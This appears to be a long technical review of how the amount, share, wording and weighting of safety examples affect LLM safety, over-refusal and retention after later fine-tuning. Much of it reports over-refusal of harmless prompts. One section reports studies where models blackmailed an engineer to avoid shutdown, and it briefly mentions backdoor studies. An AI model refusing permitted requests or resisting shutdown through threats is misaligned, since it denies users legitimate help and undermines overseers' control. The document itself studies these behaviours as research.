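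Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, also tested how well safety lasts when a model is later fine-tuned on harmless instructions. They trained two pretrained models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 1,000 safety examples each, mixed with 9,000 to 250 harmless ones, so the safety share ranged from 10% to 80%. A larger share improved safety both straight after this training and after the later fine-tuning, but retention improved faster than immediate safety. At the highest shares, immediate safety stopped improving and answers to ordinary requests got worse.

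A developer who tests only the freshly trained model would underestimate the effect of a larger share of safety data. They may also need more than 1,000 safety examples to begin with. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, which used a 10% share, Qwen gave harmful answers to 29% of test requests immediately after safety training and to 59% after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless instructions. They attribute part of this fragility to formulaic refusals, which are a problem with the kind of safety data rather than its amount.

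Mou and colleagues' sweep and the Manacá scan share a design weakness. Cutting the harmless examples from 9,000 to 250 also shortens the run from 10,000 examples to 1,250. The poorer answers at high shares of safety data may therefore come from too few harmless examples rather than too much safety data.

The evidence is stronger that the share of safety data controls how readily a model refuses prompts in general, including harmless ones. When Zbib and colleagues trained five models on refusals alone, three refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten updates (320 examples). Bianchi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples with 20,000 others, and their models refused harmless prompts nowhere near that often.

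The number of safety examples may matter more for which harms a model can recognise, since 100 examples can't cover as many kinds of harm as 10,000. None of the five sweeps tests this by increasing the number of safety examples while keeping their share of the data constant. Lambert and colleagues trained on proportional subsamples of the Tülu 3 mixture, which keeps the share constant, but they discuss average performance, not safety.

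Counting every safety example equally can also mislead. When Kang and colleagues left out their 81 refusals, the attack success rate of their computer-use agent more than doubled. Leaving out the 460 examples of avoiding a hazard only lowered it from 33.7% to 32.3%, although the agent then completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* that 2,000 preference examples reduced attack success rate by 10% to 30% in models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The number of examples needed may not grow much with model size, although these models had all been through safety training already, so the examples only had to improve existing safety behaviour.

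Studies of planted behaviours, in which a model learns to react to a hidden cue, found that roughly the same number of examples was enough to teach the behaviour even as the amount of clean data grew. This may not carry over to safety, because a planted behaviour is usually one narrow response that nothing else in the data contradicts, while safe behaviour has to cover many kinds of request and compete with a general tendency to comply.

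The largest gap in the evidence is at low shares of safety data. All three sweeps that hold the number of safety examples constant use shares of 10% or more, so they don't measure how well 3,000 safety examples work when the capability data grow from 27,000 examples (a 10% safety share) to 297,000 (a 1% share).

### The cost to other skills

Adding safety data had little effect on other skills in the Tülu 3 experiments. Lambert and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B once on their full SFT mixture and once on the same mixture without its safety data. The average score on their safety tests was 93.1% with the safety data and 74.7% without it. The average over the other 11 tests was 57.1 with it and 56.5 without.

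| Test | With safety data | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety average | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 71.0 |

The model trained without safety data scored slightly higher on mathematics and slightly lower on programming and instruction following. Lambert and colleagues call the safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that adding it left most other scores roughly unchanged. They did not measure the angle between gradients. The model trained without safety data still scored 74.7% on safety, perhaps because its general data included conversations with GPT-4 that contained refusals.

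Mou and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance. Their mixture of 4,000 safety and 12,000 general examples reduced Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 71.2% to 61.4%, and Llama's from 45.8% to 42.0%.

The main difference is probably the starting point. Lambert and colleagues began with a pretrained model and taught it mathematics, code and safety in the same run, with over 800,000 other examples. Mou and colleagues retrained all the parameters of finished assistants on a small dataset, which could overwrite skills that the original developers had built with far better data. Their main comparison includes no run on the 12,000 general examples alone, so part of the decline may come from the general data. Learning to refuse did not in itself require Qwen to get worse at mathematics. When they trained it on the same safety examples with LoRA and no general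 data, it still scored 70.2% on MATH-500 and its ASR on WildJailbreak fell to 7.8%.

The two studies also used different safety data. Mou and colleagues used only jailbreak prompts with safe answers, which made up 25% of the mixture. The Tülu 3 safety data made up 11.8% of its mixture and included harmless prompts. Lambert and colleagues found that these contrasting examples helped prevent over-refusal.

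Some measured losses of skill come from over-refusal. After full training on safety examples alone, Llama's MMLU score fell from 54.5% to 9.3%. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and a model that scores 9% must often be failing to choose an option. Reading a sample of its answers would show whether it had forgotten the subject or was refusing the question.

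It also matters whether the developer adds safety data or replaces other data with it. Lambert and colleagues' comparison measures the effect of adding safety data, because the other data stayed the same. At a fixed total, every safety example replaces a capability example, so a 60% safety share in Minder and colleagues' sweep leaves 120,000 general conversations out of 300,000. At low shares the difference is small. Raising the safety share of the invented mixture from 1% to 5% means either adding about 12,600 safety examples, which makes training 4% longer, or replacing 12,000 of the 297,000 capability examples.

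### A small grid for the invented mixture

Published results suggest trying safety shares of roughly 1% to 10%, but the best share depends on the model and the data. A developer can look for it with a small grid that varies the number of safety examples and their share separately. Each cell below gives the number of capability examples to combine with that row's safety examples.

| Safety examples | 1% share | 3% share | 9% share |
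|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 32,333 | 10,111 |
| 3,000 | 297,000 | 97,000 | 30,333 |
| 9,000 | not possible | 291,000 | 91,000 |

The missing cell would need 891,000 capability examples. The other eight runs together process about 978,000 examples, which is a little more than three passes through the full mixture. The bottom row requires 6,000 new safety examples, because repeating the old ones would not add variety.

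To keep the runs comparable, the developer should:

1. make each smaller dataset a random subset of the larger ones;
2. keep the same ratio of refusals to harmless look-alikes in every run, for example two to one;
3. use the same starting model, batch size, peak learning rate and way of averaging the loss;
4. measure ASR, over-refusal and the main capabilities on prompts absent from training;
5. fine-tune each finished model briefly on harmless data, then measure ASR again;
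6. repeat at least one run with different random seeds to see how much results vary by chance.

Along a row, the safety examples stay the same while their share of the data rises. If ASR falls from left to right, capability data are diluting the safety examples, and the developer can raise their share or give them more weight. Down a column, the share stays the same while the number of safety examples rises, which also makes the runs longer. If ASR falls down a column, either more examples or longer training is helping. The developer therefore needs to check an unusually short run at a higher learning rate or with a second pass through the data before blaming a poor result on too few examples.

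Suppose that with 3,000 safety examples, attack success rate (ASR) is 18% at a 1% share, 9% at 3% and 8% at 9%, while over-refusal is 6%, 8% and 19%. Raising the share from 1% to 3% is worthwhile, but raising it to 9% isn't, because ASR falls by only 1 more point while over-refusal rises by 11. If 9,000 safety examples at a 3% share reduce ASR to 4% with over-refusal still at 8%, then collecting the 6,000 extra examples also helps. That run already includes 291,000 capability examples, so the developer could use the model without another full training run.

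The curve will flatten somewhere, and a plateau can have several causes, such as a test that is too small or too easy. In the Manacá scan, the model refused all 16 harmful requests at three different settings, so the test could not have shown any further improvement. A harder set of a few hundred requests, including jailbreaks, would show whether the model is still improving.

The model may also have learned all it can from the safety examples. If tests on unfamiliar kinds of harmful request show that it learned too narrowly, more examples from the same source won't help, and the developer needs different ones. If the model handles those requests well, the amount is probably sufficient for that behaviour. It may still be too little for retention, which kept improving in Zhang and colleagues' experiments when immediate safety had nearly stopped improving. The second ASR measurement, taken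 after the brief further fine-tuning, would show this.

If ASR on a demanding test is flat across a range of safety-data shares, both before and after further fine-tuning, the developer should choose the smallest share in that range, because over-refusal often keeps rising after ASR has stopped falling. This happened for Llama and both Qwen models between 20% and 30% refusals.

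## Choosing which safety examples to include

Two safety datasets with the same number of examples, and even the same requests, can protect a model very differently. Zhang and colleagues also ran their retention test, with a 10% safety share, on versions of Llama 3 8B that differed only in the answers to harmful requests used in their training. After later fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the version trained on stock refusals gave harmful answers to 80% of test requests, compared with 61% for the version trained on answers written for each request.

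A developer who has settled on 3,000 safety examples still has to choose the requests and word the answers. The choice of requests affects which harms the model recognises. The wording of the answers affects how long safe behaviour lasts and how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### Fixed refusals as outlier modes

Zhang and colleagues call a stock refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that" an outlier mode, because a pretrained model would be unlikely to reply that way and the wording hardly changes from one request to the next. They argue that a model learns such a response quickly but that later training easily overwrites it.

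Finished assistants already often begin their answers to harmful instructions with the same words. Zhang and colleagues gave two assistants 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and counted how often each five-word opening appeared. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of answers to harmless instructions and over 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

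Researchers trained a model to answer harmful prompts in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, with a fixed but unrelated sentence, or with a natural response explaining what was wrong with the particular request. Within about 100 updates, the model reproduced the fixed refusal almost word for word, even on harmful prompts it had not trained on. It learned the unrelated sentence just as fast. Learning a stock refusal therefore requires no more understanding of the harm than learning any other set phrase.

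Gradient measurements are consistent with this explanation. Zhang and colleagues used four harmful prompts to measure how strongly training on each kind of answer would change Llama 3 8B's output head, the final layer that turns the model's internal state into token probabilities.

| Answer to the harmful prompts | Loss | Gradient norm | Cosine with the fixed refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
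| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with a fixed explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Natural response | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

If the loss is the usual average per token, a loss of 6.74 means the model gave each token of the fixed refusal a typical probability of 0.12%, compared with 29% for the natural response. The fixed refusal's gradient is eight times as long because the model has to learn words it would almost never have written. The two gradients are nearly at right angles (cosine −0.05), so the two kinds of answer change the output head in different ways.

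The measurement covers one layer at one moment, and a fixed refusal's gradient shrinks once the model has learned the phrase. The natural responses also differ from the fixed refusals in length, in how closely they relate to the request and in how likely the model was to write them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't separate these causes.

### What later training removes

The main evidence is how often three pretrained models gave harmful answers before and after the later fine-tuning. The table shows these rates on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Ordinary answers are those that the instruction-tuned version of the same model gave when asked directly.

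| Model | Stock refusals | Ordinary answers | Natural responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Natural responses gave the lowest final harmful rate for all three models, but no version stayed safe. Only Llama clearly lost less safety with natural responses; its harmful rate rose by 25.5 points, compared with 38.0 for stock refusals. For Mistral, the two rises were nearly equal. Qwen's rate rose more after training on natural responses (29.9 points) than after training on stock refusals (25.6), so the natural-response version ended with a lower rate only because it started with one.

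A second test, which further trained Llama on 7,473 school mathematics problems, gives better evidence of retention. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with natural responses, so the model kept about a quarter of its refusals in the first case and half in the second.

Preference training gave no lasting protection either. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used it to make a version of Mistral 7B safer, but the model's harmful rate rose from 0.06% to 75.4% after the later fine-tuning. Choosing natural, helpful answers as the preferred ones reduced the final rate only to 71.3%.

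Length could explain part of the benefit of natural responses. When the finished Llama models refused, the one trained on stock refusals averaged 17 words and the one trained on natural responses averaged 71. In the invented mixture, making the refusals four times as long would raise their share of the tokens from 0.10% to 0.40%. Comparing natural responses with equally long fixed explanations before and after later training would show how much the content matters, but the retention experiments did not include that comparison.

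Longer answers also need closer checking, because an explanation of why something is dangerous can include instructions for doing it. At a moderate threshold, 20.8% of the natural version's answers contained usable harmful detail, compared with 23.5% for the stock-refusal version. At a stricter threshold, the figures were 5.2% and 4.0%, respectively. None of the answers that the judge classed as refusals contained such detail, so it appeared only where the model complied with the request.

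Perplexity takes little compute to measure and can be used to compare candidate answers before training. It is the exponential of the average loss per token under the original model, so it is low for text that the model might have written. In the Llama experiment it was 38.4 for stock refusals and 3.6 for natural responses. Versions with lower perplexity tended to lose less safety, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within each model but only 0.28 across all the models together. A harmful answer may also have low perplexity under a pretrained model, so perplexity can't be used to judge whether an answer is safe.

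### Refusals that give reasons

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied how the wording of refusals affects a model's responses to harmless requests. They split each safe answer into a statement declining the request and the reasons for declining. They then fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples, keeping the requests the same and rearranging the answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The harmful requests come from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones come from XSTest.

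| Training answers to harmful requests | Harmful requests fulfilled (AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reasons | 2% / 2% | 39% |
| Reasons, then statement | 2% / 4% | 60% |
| Statement only | 3% / 2% | 48% |
| Reasons only | 2% / 6% | 71% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4% / 5% | 80% |

When the statement was moved from the beginning of the answer to the end, the model answered 21 more look-alikes per hundred. This is likely because, when every refusal opens with the same apology, the model can learn to produce it in response to an alarming word, before identifying what the user wants. The version trained on both the statement and the reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The version trained on reasons alone explained it, but still responded with a warning to a question about blowing up a house.

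The drawback was slightly more compliance with harmful requests on MaliciousInstruct. For Mistral 7B, compliance rose from 0% to 6% with reasons alone and to 8% with reasons that named the act. Removing the reasons was worse for robustness. On four tests that included jailbreaks, Llama fulfilled an average of 25% of requests after training on statements alone, 21% with statements and reasons, and 20% with reasons alone.

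Including reasons in safety examples may not always reduce over-refusal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Llama refused 9.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on natural responses and 9.2% after training on stock refusals. Over-refusal was already low in that experiment, where safety examples made up 10% of the training data rather than Kim and Kim's 20%, so it had less room to fall. Kim and Kim's main experiments measured safety immediately after training, so they don't show whether reasons alone make it last.

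A reasonable compromise for the invented mixture would be to start each refusal with a reason specific to the request and then decline clearly. The user still learns that the model won't help, and the training answers no longer all begin the same way.

### Training on the model's own answers

If unfamiliar wording makes safety fragile, another option is to let the model write its own training answers. Ordinary SFT on these answers still only shows the model how to continue a refusal that has begun well, not what to do after it has started a reply with "Sure, here is".

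On-policy self-distillation addresses this by correcting answers as the model writes them. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, call their version OPSA. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt with no special instructions.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same prompt together with an instruction to refuse if the prompt is harmful or to help if it is harmless.
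3. At each token of the answer, the copy gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

The loss at each token measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Fu and colleagues found that the largest differences on harmful prompts came in the first ten tokens, which fits the earlier evidence that a refusal depends mainly on its opening.

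They compared OPSA with SFT on answers that the model had written itself and that a safety classifier had approved. To test both methods on scarce and unbalanced data, they used 8, 16, 24, 48, 96 or 128 harmful prompts and added 1, 2, 5 or 10 times as many harmless ones. The 24 combinations ranged from 16 to 1,408 prompts in total. Each model's score was 100 minus the average of three harmfulness rates and two over-refusal rates. OPSA scored higher than SFT in all 24 combinations for Qwen3 0.6B, by 10.3 points on average, and in 22 of 24 for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, by 6.2 points.

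Harmful prompts made up between 9% and 50% of the data in this grid, so the results don't show what would happen at 1%. The combined score can also hide worse results. In the main experiment with Qwen3 1.7B, OPSA had a lower average harmfulness rate than SFT (3.9% against 13.8%) but refused more harmless prompts (11.9% against 4.6%). OPSA was also less safe than SFT for three of the five models when an attacking model kept rewriting its prompts in response to the answers.

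The method can only bring out behaviour that the frozen copy already shows when instructed. With Qwen3 0.6B, a mild instruction turned unsafe answers into safe ones on 11% of harmful requests, and the models trained with it scored 64 on average. A strict instruction did this on 78% of requests, and the models trained with it averaged 84. A pretrained model that rarely refuses under any instruction would need ordinary safety examples first.

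Fu and colleagues' strict instruction asked for "a brief, clear refusal only", which is close to the kind of answer that Zhang and colleagues found fragile. But the model generates these refusals itself, so they may be less of an outlier than a stock phrase from another source. Fine-tuning an OPSA model on harmless data would test this, but Fu and colleagues' main experiments measured only immediate safety and reasoning.

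### Spreading refusals over kinds of harm

The requests in the safety examples matter as well as the answers. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) asked which of the 2,483 safety examples published by Bianchi and colleagues to use when only a few could be included.

Pham and colleagues used a classifier to sort the pairs into refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, helpful answers to harmless requests, and needless refusals. Adding 50 examples of a single type to 20,000 Alpaca instructions reduced harm the most when those examples were refusals of harmful requests. They then used a language model to label each example by category of harm and drew equally from every category. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on SALAD-Bench, a set of harmful prompts strengthened with attacks, for a Llama 2 7B model trained with LoRA.

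| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals only, spread over categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 350 | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helped most with 100 to 150 safety examples. At 150, spreading the examples over categories without restricting them to refusals lowered the attack success rate to 23.4%, so category coverage and the restriction to refusals each contributed about half of the gain. But 250 random examples did better than the best selection of 150. A developer who can easily get another hundred examples should probably do that before refining the selection.

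The gap at 1,000 examples is small partly because both methods were drawing on the same 2,483 pairs and must often have picked the same ones. Selection could still matter in a much larger pool with gaps in its coverage. (The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% more data. In its tables, a reduction of that size takes 100 examples, which is 0.5%.)

Sorting examples by behaviour also helps find mistakes. In one example from the pool, the user asked for research on Kentucky's laws on store robbery, and the answer warned them that robbery is illegal. Examples like this directly train the model to over-refuse. In a set of 3,000, they are worth removing or rewriting, however the developer chooses the rest.

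Using only refusals as safety examples can also lead to over-refusal. It rose with the number of refusals in both Pham and colleagues' experiments and Bianchi and colleagues' earlier sweep.

### Harmless look-alikes and hard examples

Safety data can also contain many refusals but few look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute over-refusal to harmful prompts and look-alikes producing very similar gradients throughout safety training. Updates that made the model more likely to refuse harmful prompts therefore also made it more likely to refuse look-alikes. When Lu and colleagues trained models on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 refusals, the two larger models refused over 90% of harmful prompts but also more than 20% of look-alikes.

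A simplified calculation shows what look-alikes with helpful answers contribute. Suppose that every example pulls equally hard and that the cosine similarity between the two groups' gradients is k. With H refusals and B helpful answers to look-alikes, the tendency to refuse changes by

on harmful requests: H − k·B

on look-alikes: k·H − B

If k = 0.8 and the training data contains 2,000 refusals and no look-alikes, the tendency to refuse rises by 2,000 units on harmful requests and 1,600 on harmless ones. Adding 1,000 look-alikes changes these figures to 1,200 and 600, and adding 2,000 changes them to 400 and −400. Look-alikes therefore make the model less ready to refuse harmful requests too, but the gap between the two groups grows from 400 to 600 and then 800. The gap equals (1 − k)(H + B), where H is the number of refusals and B the number of look-alikes, so a look-alike helps the model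 tell the groups apart as much as a refusal does.

These numbers exaggerate the loss of safety, because real training isn't linear and examples that the model already handles well have little effect. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) report an experiment with a result in the same direction. To find the jailbreaks that were hardest for a particular model, they had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts 64 times, and three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. They defined a prompt's hardness as the share of its answers that were harmful.

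Gupta and colleagues left out the 2,607 prompts to which the model never gave a harmful answer. They also dropped the five that always produced harmful answers, because the model had written no safe answer to learn from, which left 2,388. They trained on the harder half of these, using one of the model's own safe answers to each prompt. In other runs, they alternated the harder prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, such as role-play with an innocent request. The table gives the results on new prompts.

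| Training data | ASR on jailbreaks | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest half with look-alikes, 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half with look-alikes, 1:1 | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Adding the look-alikes raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 3 points and reduced refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts by 35 points. This is worthwhile for most uses, although the model still refused more than twice as many of these prompts as before training. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with more over-refusal. It refused 14% of these prompts before training, 90% after training on hard prompts, and 66% with look-alikes added.

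Choosing the hardest prompts was less clearly useful. Compared with a random half, the hardest half lowered ASR by 2.8 points in the mixed runs but raised refusals of look-alikes by 19 points. On a second set of jailbreaks, ASR was 3.2% before training and 2.9% after training on the hardest half with look-alikes, so nearly all the safety gain disappeared there. Finding the hardest prompts also required 320,000 answers from the model, each checked by three classifiers.

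Gupta and colleagues used no capability data, and both models had already been through safety training. In the invented mixture, the 297,000 ordinary examples would also discourage the model from refusing everything. They might do less to prevent refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous, but this is untested because no run combined hard prompts with ordinary harmless ones. The experiment also doesn't show that 1:1 is the best ratio of refusals to look-alikes. A developer with 3,000 safety examples could compare 2,000 refusals and 1,000 look-alikes with 1,500 of each, and measure ASR and over-refusal for both.

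Lu and colleagues propose training the model, before safety training, to represent harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes differently internally, so that learning to refuse the harmful prompts has less effect on how it responds to the look-alikes. They report less over-refusal with little loss of safety or general ability. The developer still has to collect the look-alikes.

### Similarity to later training data

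A developer who knows how customers will fine-tune a model can also consider this when choosing safety examples. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that safety examples protect less well when they resemble the later training data.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B as an assistant on 52,000 conversations and a selection of safety examples that varied between versions. They then trained it on a later task, either Alpaca or SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries. To compare the safety examples with the later task, they ran both through a model without safety training and recorded its internal state at the last token of each example. They selected the safety examples most similar to the later task, the least similar ones or a random set. The table gives the percentage of harmful test requests that produced an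 unsafe answer after the later training.

| Safety examples | Later data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 5,000 | SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| 1,000 | SAMSum | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |

Before the later training, the three selections of each size were almost equally safe, at about 7% for 5,000 examples and 21% to 22% for 1,000, so the difference is in how well that safety lasted. The difference is modest, and the Alpaca row breaks the pattern because the random 1,000 did worst there. The largest gap on harmless data was 10.3 points, for a 13-billion-parameter model that Hsiung and colleagues later trained on SAMSum.

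They suggest that the model processes similar data through the same internal pathways, so later training overwrites the parameters that encode safety. Lu and colleagues' account of similar gradients would lead to a similar prediction. If a customer's data contain requests like the harmful ones in the safety set, but paired with helpful answers, each training step towards those answers weakens the refusals.

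With all 7,774 safety examples, the harmful rate after later training was 32.3% on Alpaca and 29.7% on SAMSum, lower than with any of the smaller selections. The results therefore don't justify discarding safety data that resemble the expected task. Similarity matters when a developer has to choose a subset, but choosing by similarity requires knowing the later task, and a developer who releases a model's weights to the public usually doesn't know it.

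### Safety beyond refusals

Refusal examples teach a model what to do when a user asks for something harmful, but an agent can also cause harm that nobody requested. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested models in fictional ethical dilemmas where, for example, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, reports that training on similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well reduced blackmail only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also included the ethical reasoning behind the choice, the rate fell to 3%. As in Kim and Kim's experiment, the reasons in an answer changed what the model learned from it.

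In another dataset, much less like the test, the model advises users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. About 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test result as much as roughly 85 million tokens of dilemmas modelled on the test. The model never faced such a dilemma itself in the advice data, so the improvement carried over from advising others to its own conduct.

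Kutasov and colleagues also got good results from training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why) and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits, which is another example of narrow learning. Narrow learning may also help explain why adding refusals barely changed the answers to moral dilemmas in Minder and colleagues' sweep, since refusals show the model which requests to turn down but contain little about how to weigh one duty against another.

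Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. These models differ in many ways besides their training data, so the controlled comparisons are better evidence of the training data's effect than these scores.

The sizes of the two safety datasets matter a great deal when safety data must stay a minority. The capability answers in the invented mixture contain about 178 million tokens. If every token counted towards the loss, adding the 3 million tokens of advice would make safety data 1.7% of training, while adding 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas instead would make it almost a third.

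## Giving safety examples more weight in the loss

A developer who has chosen the 3,000 safety examples can increase the examples' influence without collecting more. Upweighting multiplies the loss on each safety example by a factor above one, without changing how often the example is sampled. It takes a line or two of code and no extra training updates. Its effectiveness is in doubt because, in theory and in experiments on classifiers, the effect of a weight often fades as training goes on.

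### From a weight to an effective share

With a weight m on the safety examples, the mixture loss becomes

L = (m·p·L_safety + (1−p)·L_capability) / (m·p + 1−p)

The effective safety share is the part of the total weight that falls on safety examples:

m·p / (m·p + 1−p)

When safety examples make up 1% of the data (p = 0.01), a weight of 11 raises their share of the total weight in the loss to 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.99), or 10%. The 3,000 safety examples then count as much as 33,000 unweighted ones would.

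This holds if the software averages the loss per example. If it averages per token, and the safety examples are 60-token refusals while the capability answers are 600 tokens long, the same weight has far less effect.

| Weight on safety examples | Effective share, per-example averaging | Effective share, per-token averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.10% |
| 5.2 | 5% | 0.52% |
| 11 | 10% | 1.1% |
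| 99 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 110 | 53% | 10% |

Two developers who both report "a weight of 11" may therefore be training in quite different ways. The effective share is also only an average over batches. Weighting has no effect on batches that contain no safety example, while in a batch with one, a weight of 11 gives that example 8% of the total. The updates are less even, then, than if training drew safety examples more often.

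Refusals and harmless look-alikes may need separate weights. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a model for businesses, describes splitting the safety data into examples the model should refuse and examples it should answer, so that the team could balance the two during training. The earlier simplified calculation, with 2,000 refusals, 1,000 look-alikes and a gradient similarity of 0.8, shows the problem with increasing the weight on refusals alone. A weight of 11 on the refusals raises the push towards refusing look-alikes from 600 units to 16,600. The same weight on both groups raises it to only 6,600, and the push towards refusing harmful requests then exceeds the push towards refusing look-alikes by 6,600 units instead of 4,600.

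### Why the effect can fade

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights no longer had a clear effect on the predictions. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Models that differed only in their random starting point agreed about as often (78%).

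A weight matters when a model has to trade one example off against another, but a large network can often fit every training example. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, never quite reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps making the model's outputs more extreme. The examples nearest the decision boundary come to dominate the remaining loss, and the boundary drifts to the position with the largest margin on both sides. That position depends on where the examples lie. As Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, a weight of 11 is equivalent to 11 copies of the same example, all in the same place, so the weight doesn't change where the boundary ends up.

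The smallest case has one safety example at x = −1 and one capability example at x = +1. The model computes a score wx + b, and it complies if the score is positive and refuses if it is negative. With a weight of 11 on the safety example, the loss is

11·ln(1 + e^(b−w)) + ln(1 + e^(−w−b))

The boundary lies where the score is zero, at x = −b/w. For a given slope w, the best b balances the pull of the two examples. When w is large, the balance is

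11·e^(b−w) = e^(−w−b)

so b = −(ln 11)/2 and the boundary lies at about (ln 11)/(2w). Without the weight it would lie at 0.

| Slope w | Boundary, by the formula | Boundary, solved exactly | Probability of complying with the capability example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 94% |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 99.998% |

When the slope w is 2, the extra weight on the safety example makes the model refuse most of the ambiguous requests between the two examples. Training keeps increasing w because a steeper slope lowers the loss on both examples, and as w grows, the boundary moves back towards the middle.

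It moves back very slowly, though. In this example e^w grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates, so reaching w = 12 takes about e^10, or 22,000, times as many updates as reaching w = 2. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the general result for linear models. If some boundary separates the classes, gradient descent approaches the one with the largest margin whatever the (positive) weights, and the remaining difference from that boundary shrinks like 1/log t after t updates. The weights still affect how fast it gets there.

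If no boundary separates the classes, the weights have a lasting effect, because the model must get some examples wrong and the weights determine which. The weights matter much less if the model can fit all the training data, even when some labels are wrong. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels at random, the weights still made little difference because the network memorised the wrong labels.

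Long training with weights can also make a model worse. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) describes fine-tuning classifiers on online comments (CivilComments) and photographs of faces, with extra weight on the rarer class. Accuracy on the group the model handled worst collapsed during training, which the paper attributes to overfitting to the few heavily weighted examples. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports a similar decline when the weights balanced finer groups instead of classes. The equivalent for safety data would be a model that has memorised its 3,000 examples but handles other harmful requests no better than before.

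### Ways to keep the effect

The easiest remedy is **early stopping**, which means ending training before the effect of the weights has faded. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by update 40 but needed 183 updates for the rare ones. With weights, it learned all the distinctions more evenly, by about update 70.

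They explain this with a simplified linear network, in which the time needed to learn a distinction is

T = 1/(σ·λ)

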